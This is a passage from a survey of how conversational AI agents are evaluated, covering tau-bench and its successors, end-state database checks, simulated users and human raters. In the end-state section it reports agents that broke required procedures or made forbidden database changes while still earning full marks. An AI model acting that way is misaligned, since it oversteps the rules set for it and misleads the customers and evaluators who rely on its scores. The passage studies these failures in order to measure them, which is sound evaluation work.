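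Claude Opus 5's pass^20 is far above the figure in the last column, so it must be very reliable on some tasks and fail often on others. Its lead over Kimi-K3 grows from 9 points on one attempt to 30 points over twenty. On CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 scores highest of these three models on a single attempt but lowest on three attempts in a row. The simulated user causes some of the variation between attempts, so pass^k does not depend only on the agent.

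### When the user has tools too

In τ-bench only the agent can change anything, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) adds a mobile phone company to τ-bench's shop and airline. The simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a mock phone, including one that switches airplane mode on or off, and the agent has 13 tools for the company's records. If a customer has no mobile data because airplane mode is on, the agent has to find this out by asking questions and then tell the customer what to do.

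A program builds these tasks from small faults. Each fault has one or more functions that create it, such as turning on airplane mode, and others that fix it. It also has an assertion, a condition the final state must meet, such as the phone having service. Combining faults produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program checks that the assertions hold after all the fixes, and that the task is still unsolved before the last fix.

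In 2025, GPT-4.1 succeeded at 34% of the phone tasks, compared with 74% in the shop and 56% at the airline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 49% on the phone tasks. To test whether guiding the customer made the tasks harder, Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent the phone's tools as well, along with a written description of the problem. Having to guide a customer lowered success by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini relative to this version. Both models also did better when the researchers kept the customer but supplied the correct sequence of tool calls, so working out the solution was also hard. Evaluators can make both comparisons on a system that keeps no explicit dialogue state, because the comparisons change only what the agent receives.

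### More than one right ending

The phone tasks use assertions instead of an exact match, which helps when several outcomes would be acceptable. For example, four restaurants may suit a user who wants cheap Italian food in the centre. An exact match would require one of them to be chosen as the correct answer in advance, and τ-bench would give the simulated user a reason to prefer it. An assertion can check only that the newly booked restaurant is Italian, cheap and in the centre.

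But an assertion tests only what it mentions. An agent that made the booking and also deleted another customer's would pass unless another assertion covered the remaining records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) addresses this by checking both a target state, which the agent should bring about, and a protected state, which it should leave alone. Some of the 555 tasks also check the agent's actions, their order or its reply, and an agent has to pass every check that applies. The 16 systems tested succeeded on 64% to 84% of the tasks. Thinkingbox likewise accepts any valid route but rejects missing, wrong or extra changes.

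ToolSandbox, another benchmark with a database and a simulated user, also checks events during the conversation. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) lists it as having 1,032 scenarios, 34 tools, and checks for "milestones", which are events that should happen, and "minefields", which are events that should not. A comparison of final databases would miss a harmful step that the agent later undoes. These checks can detect such a step, but only if the evaluator anticipated it.

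Evaluators also have to decide what counts as part of the state. An early version of Sierra's banking tasks compared databases that included a log of tool calls. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) shows that an agent could fail for looking up a list of accounts once more than necessary, even though no business record had changed. Version 1.0.1 fixed this.

### Banking, speech and the latest scores

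Those banking tasks are part of Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which came out in March 2026 with two new settings and corrections to the older tasks. In the banking setting, the agent has to search 698 documents to find the rules for a request, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. To resolve a disputed payment, for instance, it may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The score still depends on whether the agent made the correct changes to the database.

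The best model at release, GPT-5.2, succeeded at about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, the success rate rose only to 40%, so poor searching explained only some of the failures.

The other new setting moves the existing shop, airline and phone tasks to simulated calls with background noise, accents and interruptions. *τ-Voice* (2026) explains that errors from the audio carry over into later turns. For example, if an agent mishears a letter in a customer's name, it can't find the account, and every later step fails. Text models that reason before answering completed about 85% of these tasks, and those that don't completed about 54%. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions.

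An end-state check needs no output from a speech recogniser, unlike the PARADISE satisfaction functions for spoken systems. The evaluator can therefore apply the same check to a typed conversation and a phone call, and the difference in scores shows how much worse the system performs with speech.

The room left for improvement depends on the setting. By May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects published results, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on the phone tasks. That month, Barres reported that the best banking score had risen to 37.4%. At the start of December, the top score was 51.3% on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

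| Setting | Early best score | Latest best score | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support, in text | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6, by May 2026) | almost none |
| Banking, in text | about 25% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) | about half |

The phone tasks no longer distinguish the best models. On the banking tasks, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 score within a point of Qwen3.8 Max, so the order of the three means little.

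The banking figure may understate what the strongest models can do, because some developers have stopped reporting τ-bench results. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* lists dozens of scores but none from τ-bench. That month, Artificial Analysis also replaced the banking tasks in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, which covers workflows across business software rather than customer conversations. GPT-6 Astra achieved 68.5% of the objectives there, with a score of zero for any task in which it broke a safety rule, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks. The first figure includes partial credit, so reporting it alone can make an agent look much more capable than it is.

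### Replacing the database with a language model

Building a working database and tools takes a lot of effort. *AppWorld*, an earlier benchmark, needed about 60,000 lines of code for its simulated apps, another 40,000 for the tests, and more than a year of work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, by researchers at PayPal, proposes "proxy state-based evaluation", in which language models simulate the database instead.

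The researchers wrote 208 scenarios about shopping and payment accounts. In one, the user has a balance of $100, wants white running shoes in size 10, and always adds $200 when the balance is too low. The scenario also lists the shop's catalogue and the expected final state, which is a balance of $300 and no purchases. After each tool call, a language model reads the whole history and records what the database would now contain. Another model simulates the tools and answers from that inferred state. At the end, an LLM judge compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

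The evaluator therefore tracks state, even though the dialogue system keeps no explicit state. In an ordinary end-state check, the database is correct by definition, but here a tracking error can change both the conversation and the score.

Suppose the agent adds $200 to a $100 balance and the tracker misses it. If the agent then checks the balance, the simulated tool reports $100, and the agent may add another $200. If it doesn't check, the judge finds $100 in the final state and fails the agent, even though it did everything right. The opposite mistake, recording a payment that didn't go through, could let a failed task pass.

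Three people checked 50 of the states the tracker had inferred after tool calls and judged 92% of them correct. If errors were independent, about a third of conversations with five tool calls would contain at least one wrong state. Not every error would affect the result, because the tracker rereads the full history each time and may get the next state right.

The researchers also replaced the tracker with a weaker model, GPT-4o. The rate at which the simulated tools returned made-up information rose from 1.33% to 3.61%, because their outputs were based on worse states. The paper doesn't report how much the agents' scores changed, which an evaluator would need to know before using a cheaper tracker.

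The paper reports over 90% agreement between people and its LLM judges, which looks like an average over three kinds of judgement. Agreement was 94.7% on whether the simulated tools had made something up, and the same for the simulated user, but only 82.7% on whether the agent had completed the goal, which determines the score. The paper says these figures are the share of 50 conversations on which two experts and the judge all agreed, but no whole number of conversations out of 50 gives 82.7%. The figure would fit 124 agreements out of 150 if the three raters were compared in pairs. If so, all three agreed on the goal in only 37 conversations, or 74%.

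The ranking of agents seems more reliable than their scores. The researchers tried three combinations of models as simulators and judge, and five agents ranked in the same order each time. But GPT-5's score ranged from 76% to 87%, and a small Qwen model's from 54% to 66%. Scores are comparable only if the same models served as simulators and judge.

The scenarios can contain mistakes too. In the shoe example, the agent is supposed to show the user no shoes, because all the running shoes cost more than $100. But after the user adds $200, they can afford a $139 pair in the catalogue. The restriction may apply only before the payment, but this isn't stated in the scenario, so a judge could reasonably fail an agent for offering what the user asked for.

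This kind of test is a sensible way to compare versions of an agent before its real tools exist. Once there is a test database, comparing its contents directly takes fewer resources and removes the tracker as a source of error.

### What an end-state check misses

Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's rules by returning Mei's water bottle without asking her to confirm, and still get full marks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench. An automatic tool that compares logs with the agent's instructions found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of the 58 conversations (83%).

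That figure covers breaches of any kind, and serious ones may be much rarer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) looked for two specific breaches in 1,368 runs of the shop tasks. In 17 runs, the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of these runs got full marks. In three more, it modified the items before changing an address, although the rules require changing the address first, and all three got full marks. An evaluator who cares about such rules has to check the log of tool calls as well as the database.

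Refusals are harder to check. If Mei asks to exchange items from an order she has already returned, the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that explains the rule does this, but so does one that misunderstands her or stops responding. The list of required outputs can distinguish these cases only if the agent should have mentioned a specific fact.

The database is much better evidence when an agent wrongly agrees to a request. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's shop and airline tasks and found 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change. An LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what information it had, and a stronger judge still passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by checking for changes where none should have occurred. It doesn't check what the change was, so it would miss a booking for the wrong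 hour. Across all the conversations, the LLM judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time, so the two aren't interchangeable.

Requests for information don't change the database, so there is nothing to check there. In one of the 2,620 problems in Gholami and colleagues' *ToolTurns*, the user asks when a "big game" is, and the agent has to find out that they mean the Los Angeles Lakers. An LLM judge decides whether the answer met the request. The best agent resolved 69.6% of single requests but only 39.8% of whole three-request conversations. τ-bench can handle such tasks when the answer is a fixed string like "54.04", but not when the answer could take many forms.

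The database also doesn't record how the agent treated the customer. An agent that lectured Mei about her debts before returning the bottle would still get a full score. Gholami and colleagues found that ranking models by dialogue quality could produce a very different order from ranking them by success. An evaluator can use the logs to add PARADISE's simpler cost measures, such as turns and elapsed time, but detecting rudeness requires a person or an LLM judge.

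Like PARADISE's key, all these checks require someone to know the right outcome beforehand, so an evaluator can't apply them directly to real customers' requests.

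## Who plays the user

An end-state check also needs someone to make the request and answer the agent's questions. The evaluator can pay people to do this, write a program that follows rules, or prompt a language model to play the user, as τ-bench does. This choice can change a system's score by more than ten points.

| | Paid participants | Rule-based program | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
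| Cost | about ten minutes of paid time per conversation | expert work on the rules, then almost nothing | a written instruction per task, then cents per conversation |
| Repeatability | low, since each repeat needs new people | high | moderate, since replies vary and developers withdraw models |
| Realism | highest, though participants act out someone else's request | sensible replies, but only those the rules allow | fluent, but often too polite and forthcoming |

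Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected participants in *Lost in Simulation* to need 35 to 40 minutes for four shop tasks. At that rate, one pass through τ-bench's 165 tasks takes about 26 hours of paid time, and eight passes take more than 200. By contrast, having GPT-5.6-Sol play the user in chats without tools costs about 14 cents per conversation, based on estimates in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026).

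### A stack of things to say

The best-known rule-based design is the agenda-based simulator. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced it in 2007, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, because they wanted to train a dialogue system before they had any data from users. The simulated user has a goal, which the system never sees, and an agenda, which is a stack of things it still has to say. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) sets out how the agenda changes:

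1. The program adds an "inform" item for each of the user's constraints, a "request" item for each thing the user wants to know, and "bye" at the bottom.
2. At each user turn, it removes one or more items from the top and turns them into a message. It can combine several items if they are of the same kind.
3. After each system turn, it puts any new items that the system's words call for on top.
4. It then deletes duplicates and items that no longer matter, such as a request for a phone number the system has already given.

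The conversation ends when the agenda is empty. In an invented example, the user wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre and its phone number.

| System's turn | Change to the agenda | User's message | Still on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I help? | none | Italian food, in the centre | price, phone, bye |
| Indian food, in the centre? | adds "food = Italian" | No, Italian | price, phone, bye |
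| What price range? | adds "price = cheap", deletes the duplicate | Cheap | phone, bye |
| Names a restaurant and gives its number | deletes the request for the phone number | Goodbye | nothing |

Unlike the user in a recorded conversation, the agenda-based user can respond to this system's own mistake.

Schatzmann and colleagues found their simulator realistic enough to train a system that did well with human subjects. But writing the rules for a simulator is hard. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reports that even a simple restaurant search has many corner cases, although writing rules avoids the need for thousands of annotated conversations.

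End-to-end systems add a further difficulty because they read and write ordinary text, while the agenda contains formal items such as "request phone". The evaluator therefore needs one program to interpret the system's replies and another to phrase the user's. If the first program misreads "What's your budget?", the simulated user answers the wrong question, and the dialogue may fail even though the system made no mistake. Takanobu and colleagues' simulated user had components of this kind, and its results correlated only moderately with those from people.

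A language model can play the user without either program. It reads the agent's reply and writes the next message, and the evaluator can set up a new task with a paragraph of instructions. However, the model usually keeps no agenda, so it may leave out some requirements.

### 451 people in place of the simulator

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models play customers. The researchers ran τ-bench with 451 paid participants from the United States, who read the task instructions, talked to an agent built on GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 shop and airline tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

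The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding at most 77.8% of the time. It did worse than with people when the customer was any of four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism, so a low success rate is not evidence that a simulator is lifelike.

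One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same details in full, polite sentences. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. The pattern held across the tasks:

| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
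| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers combined such comparisons into an index of likeness from 0 to 100. For a behaviour with rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o's score for politeness is therefore $2\times 15.3/(49.0+15.3)\times 100$, or about 48. Averages of these scores make up four of the index's six parts: style, amount of information, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth part compares survey ratings, and the sixth compares the agent's success rates. For the sixth, the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and calculated a calibration error,

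$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b w_b\,\bigl|p_{\text{sim}}(b)-p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}(b)$ and $p_{\text{human}}(b)$ are the success rates in difficulty group $b$, and $w_b$ is the group's share of the tasks.

| Who plays the user | Likeness index | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
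| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a newer model is not necessarily a more lifelike user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest scores, but success rates with it as the user matched those with people as closely as two groups of people matched each other. An evaluator who needs realistic success rates should therefore rely on the calibration error rather than the overall index.

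The behavioural parts of the index are also rough, because they count words and patterns. A user who writes "useless" adds to the score for reactions to errors even if the agent has made no error.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the differences between simulated and human users by changing the prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. The likeness index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

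Language models were not reliable substitutes for people in the survey either. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that its simulators, trained to rate each of the assistant's turns, agreed better with human ratings of 909 tutoring and writing conversations than prompted models did.

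### When the user and the database disagree

The participants' verdicts also differed from τ-bench's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check (zero reward) successful, and about 67% of those that passed (full reward). They considered the other 33% of the passing conversations failed or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also nearly the same in both groups.

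Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the reward does not capture quality as people perceive it. This doesn't mean that the reward is wrong, because several things could make a user call a zero-reward conversation successful:

- The agent changed the wrong thing and the user didn't notice.
- The agent reached an acceptable result that the answer key did not allow. Later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench.
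- The participant misread the instructions and asked for something slightly different, which the agent then did correctly.

Some of the 33% may be correct refusals. In the survey, participants could answer that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy it had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with that answer received full reward.

The published figures do not show how common each cause was. An evaluator with both kinds of verdict can read a sample of the disagreements and sort them by cause. Unnoticed errors count against the agent, acceptable alternatives mean the key needs correcting, and misread instructions are not a fault in either the agent or the key.

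### The answer depends on which people

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated and human users on τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. On all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulating the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With human participants from the United States, it was 45.2%.

Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading because the participants did only 18 tasks, chosen to cover every level of difficulty. To choose them, the researchers ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is therefore 50.0% by design, and the gap between simulation and people is about 5 points, not 22 or more.

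The average also hides a large difference between participants. About half the Americans identified as White speakers of Standard American English, and the rest as Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| User | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated by GPT-4o | 50.0% | – |
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
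| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

On average, results with the simulated customer were about right for the first group of Americans and 11 points too optimistic for the second. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, in 39.0% of conversations compared with 25.2%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

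Changing the simulator's prompt lowered the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. Telling the simulator to limit its politeness lowered the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city lowered the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and home city raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

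### Do simulators make tasks too easy?

Both teams found that simulated customers are more polite than people and that the agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode" that inflates success, but Seshadri and colleagues found that it overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest. With American users, their agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the three tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on the three where it had previously succeeded 60% of the time.

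The way the researchers chose the hardest tasks probably explains part of the result for them. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably not hopeless. The agent would have done better on them in a second set of runs, even with the same simulator. This selection effect cannot explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because repeat runs would tend to move towards the average for all the shop tasks, which was about 68%. But with three tasks at each level, one unusual task could account for much of the drop.

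The larger study is better evidence about the average because it covered nine times as many tasks and graded difficulty by averaging over all the simulators. For most general-purpose models, then, the success rate in simulation is probably too high. The size of the error depends on the model, the task and the user, so no fixed correction can be subtracted.

Both human figures are imperfect standards. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the human failures reflect the vagueness of real customers, which a test should include. Others may come from participants acting out a request that wasn't theirs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge approved for effort and role-playing.

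Someone choosing between two agents most needs to know whether simulated users rank them as people do. Neither study can show this, because both compared users while keeping the agent fixed.

### Models trained to act as users

One fix is to train the model that plays the user on messages users have written. Developers train ordinary chat models to be helpful, and this helpfulness carries over when the models play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes test conversations in which the user asks a quiz question and the assistant, unsure of the answer, asks the user for it. When GPT-4o played the user, it avoided answering its own question only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

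Their own model, UserLM-8b, stayed in its role 94% of the time. They trained it on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to predict the user's next message from the user's general aim and the conversation so far. It also learned when to end the conversation.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve 65 maths and programming problems in conversation. Its average score was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They take the lower figure as more realistic. But UserLM-8b also revealed less of the information the problems required, and far more often added requirements, such as a particular name for a function. Either can make an assistant fail, and without scores on the same problems with people as the users, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop is due to more realistic user behaviour.

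On τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the likeness index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the customer. Training on chats evidently does not prepare a model to follow a detailed customer script.

Its successor, UserLM-2.0, came out in October 2026. Gul and colleagues rewarded it for conveying the whole request, for ending the conversation at the right time, and for writing messages that a second model classified as real rather than simulated. They retrained this detector every 25 steps because, with a fixed one, the simulator had learned a single strategy of writing much longer messages over fewer turns.

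They count a simulated conversation as valid if it covers at least 80% of the request, ends properly, has no basic faults such as copying the instructions, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

| Who plays the user | Share of the request conveyed | Valid conversations | Cost of 100 valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 6.7% | $205.20 |
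| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier trained model | 60.7% | 14.1% | $2.14 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 46.2% | $0.11 |
| Real users | 96.0% | 80.2% | – |

GPT-5.6-Sol's low validity comes largely from its style, since only 10.2% of its conversations passed as human. A polished message that contains the right date is still useful for testing a booking agent. A more serious problem is that prompted models reveal too much of their request too early. Gul and colleagues compared conversations of up to six turns and found that real users had revealed 56% of their request by the end of the first message, while two prompted models had revealed 70% to 77%. An agent that never asks questions will therefore look better with the prompted models than it would with real users.

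UserLM-2.0's share of valid conversations falls from 91% for one-part requests to 13% for seven-part requests, while real users' share stays at 82%. Gul and colleagues trained and tested it only on chats without tools, so it may do no better than its predecessor in a customer service test.

### Giving the simulated user a state

The other main fix gives the simulated user the explicit record that end-to-end systems dropped. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 long travel requests with fallbacks, such as trying to book for Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. In one case the simulated user was told that Monday was full and skipped straight to Friday, and the agent would have been blamed for the resulting failure.

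The ReUST method has the language model write a short record before each message. The record lists the current task, what the user has tried, how each attempt turned out and what to do next. In the test, a request counted as correctly followed only if every step came in the right order with the right details.

| Model playing the user | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Small (32 billion parameters) | 25.2% | 16.8% |
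| Medium (70–235 billion) | 81.0% | 93.6% |
| Large (671 billion) | 84.6% | 97.4% |

The contents of the record matter. One version listed the options the user had tried and those that remained, but not whether the last attempt had worked. A medium-sized model given this record followed 35.0% of the requests, compared with 72.6% when it had no record. In half the conversations, the simulated user booked a taxi and then kept asking for the remaining car models.

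Teja and colleagues also changed only the wording of the agent's replies. When the agent reported only which task had succeeded or failed, the simulated user followed 62.8% of the requests. When the agent repeated the details of each attempt, the simulated user followed 92.8%, because the replies reminded it of what it had tried. This can distort a comparison between two agents, since the one that repeats details gets a more reliable simulated user. With ReUST, the figure stayed between 90.6% and 96.0% for all five styles of reply.

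*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the agenda, a stack that a language model controls with four commands: PUSH adds an item, POP removes one, MODIFY changes one, and WAIT leaves the stack unchanged. In a second step, the model uses the updated stack to write the user's message. This method still tracks the agenda explicitly, as the older one did, but doesn't need hand-written rules for each task.

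An LLM judge checked whether the simulated users followed their instructions. On the shop tasks, with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the user, τ²-bench's standard simulator scored 73.1% and the simulator that tracks progress towards the goal scored 91.3%. UGST, which also tracks progress but has the model rewrite the whole record as text, scored 63.1%, below the standard simulator, which keeps no record.

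Zheng and colleagues then looked at the conversations in which the agent succeeded. With the older methods, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions in 48% to 61% of them, for example by revealing information too early or accepting whatever the agent offered. With the agenda, it did so in 34%.

Repairing the simulator, with the same large Qwen3 model playing the user, raised the agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4% on the shop tasks and lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% on the airline tasks. An unreliable simulated user can help an agent by revealing too much, or hurt it by forgetting part of the request.

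ReUST and *ARGUS* make the simulated user more obedient, but not necessarily more human. Real customers backtrack, and ReUST's test counts any departure from the prescribed order as an error. But an obedient user makes failures easier to interpret, and the evaluator gets a log of what the user has asked for. If an agent books the wrong hour, the log shows whether the user ever mentioned the right one, though not what the agent understood. Nobody has to label the conversation, because the evaluator wrote the user's goal.

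### Testing the test of the simulator

Evaluators need a reliable way to tell whether a repaired simulator is better. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. For instance, they told the simulator to approve broken work, to reveal every requirement at the start, or to favour one particular agent.

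Three sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults, while the set adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. These tests used sessions in which people and agents built things like web apps and games, so the measures might do better on customer service. Still, a high likeness score is weak evidence that a simulator scores agents fairly.

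Zhou, Hsu and colleagues proposed new measures that caught all ten, though they designed them after seeing what the old measures missed. When they applied the new measures to six simulators on 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on every measure. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users, so evaluators who want to rank agents have to check the ranking directly.

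### A procedure for live evaluation

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. Together with the other findings, this suggests the following steps:

1. Run every system on the same tasks with at least three simulated users, built on models from different developers. Report the results for each one separately.
2. Keep a record of each simulated user's progress, and count the conversations in which it broke its instructions. If you exclude these conversations, exclude successes as well as failures.
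3. Have people repeat a subset of the tasks with every system. Include each domain and both easy and hard tasks, and recruit from the groups who will use the service.
4. Compare success rates on that subset only. If you chose the tasks by difficulty, use new simulated runs for the comparison.
5. Check whether people and simulators put the systems in the same order.

For the last step, the evaluator can use Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In an invented example with three systems, the success rates on the shared subset are:

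| Who plays the user | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 78% | 71% | 58% |
| Second simulator | 74% | 69% | 61% |
| Third simulator | 70% | 66% | 52% |
| People | 60% | 64% | 45% |

All three simulators rank the systems A, B, C, but people rank B above A. Two of the three pairs match, so Kendall's tau between people and any of the simulators is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. The evaluator can report that C came last with every kind of user. The simulators' agreement that A beats B may only reflect habits they share, such as giving all the details at once. To decide between A and B, the evaluator should collect more conversations between people and those two systems, because a fourth simulator may well have the same habits.

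## Judging open conversation with people and with models

A chat about films has no predefined criterion for success, so evaluators ask outside readers or a language model to judge the quality of the conversation. Users can also rate their own conversations, but an outside reader can compare several systems in one sitting and return to old conversations when a new system appears.

### Why readers disagree

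Deriu and colleagues point out that even if a good system is defined as one that gives appropriate replies, it is still unclear what "appropriate" means for a particular system or how to measure it. Two of the 20 papers on open conversation compared in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* report human evaluations without naming any quality that people rated.

Raters often disagree even when they have written definitions. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to write 800 conversations about things like choosing a car or fixing a printer. Language models then wrote alternative replies, and five people judged each reply's content, style and reasonableness. All five agreed on only about 25% of the items, and the average kappa, the chance-corrected measure that PARADISE also uses, was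 0.33. In one example, a rater marked a model's reply to a car buyer as unreasonable, though another reader might well find its list of six questions thorough.

Readers also use scales differently. Suppose a generous reader would give a good chat 5 and a dull one 4, while a strict reader would give them 3 and 2. If the generous reader sees only the dull chat and the strict reader only the good one, the dull chat gets the higher score, 4 to 3. The first system that people rate also influences their later scores, and Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that scores depended heavily on the day they were collected. A rating of 4.1 in one paper is therefore not comparable with a 3.9 in another.

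It helps to ask raters narrower questions than "How good is this reply?" Some researchers instead ask two yes-or-no questions, whether the reply makes sense and whether it is specific. "I don't know" makes sense after almost anything but is rarely specific. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) defined 16 such labels, including whether a reply ignores the user or contradicts something the user said earlier. Raters practised on three conversations with known answers, and only those who made few mistakes on the third could continue. Finch, Finch and Choi concluded that these labels suit detailed evaluation better than scales or comparisons do. Developers can also use the labels to see what to fix, but someone has to check every turn for every label.

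### One reply or the whole conversation

A reader who sees only one reply cannot know that the system gave the same one three turns earlier. Averaging the ratings of every turn doesn't fully solve this. If nine replies are rated 5 and one insult is rated 1, the average is 4.6, although few people would call that a good conversation. *Soda-Eval* (2024) argues that the lowest turn score represents a conversation better than the average does, but under this rule most of its dialogues scored 2, so the scores do little to distinguish them.

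Ratings of whole conversations contain information that turn ratings lack. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), a model that predicted ratings of conversations with voice assistants reached an F1 score of 0.73 using only turn-level signals and 0.81 when it also used signals from the whole dialogue. But a rating at the end gives more weight to what the rater remembers. Smith and colleagues found that people's final ratings were more closely related to their ratings of later turns than to those of early turns.

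### Two conversations side by side

A strict reader and a generous one can still agree on which of two conversations is better. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, built a procedure on this:

1. People chat with each system, and the evaluator stores the conversations.
2. Other readers see one conversation from each system side by side, with the systems' words highlighted.
3. They answer one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and give a reason.
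4. The evaluator counts the wins and tests whether the split could be due to chance.

Each reader's first pair of conversations was a check, with a person in one and a weak chatbot in the other. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who preferred the chatbot.

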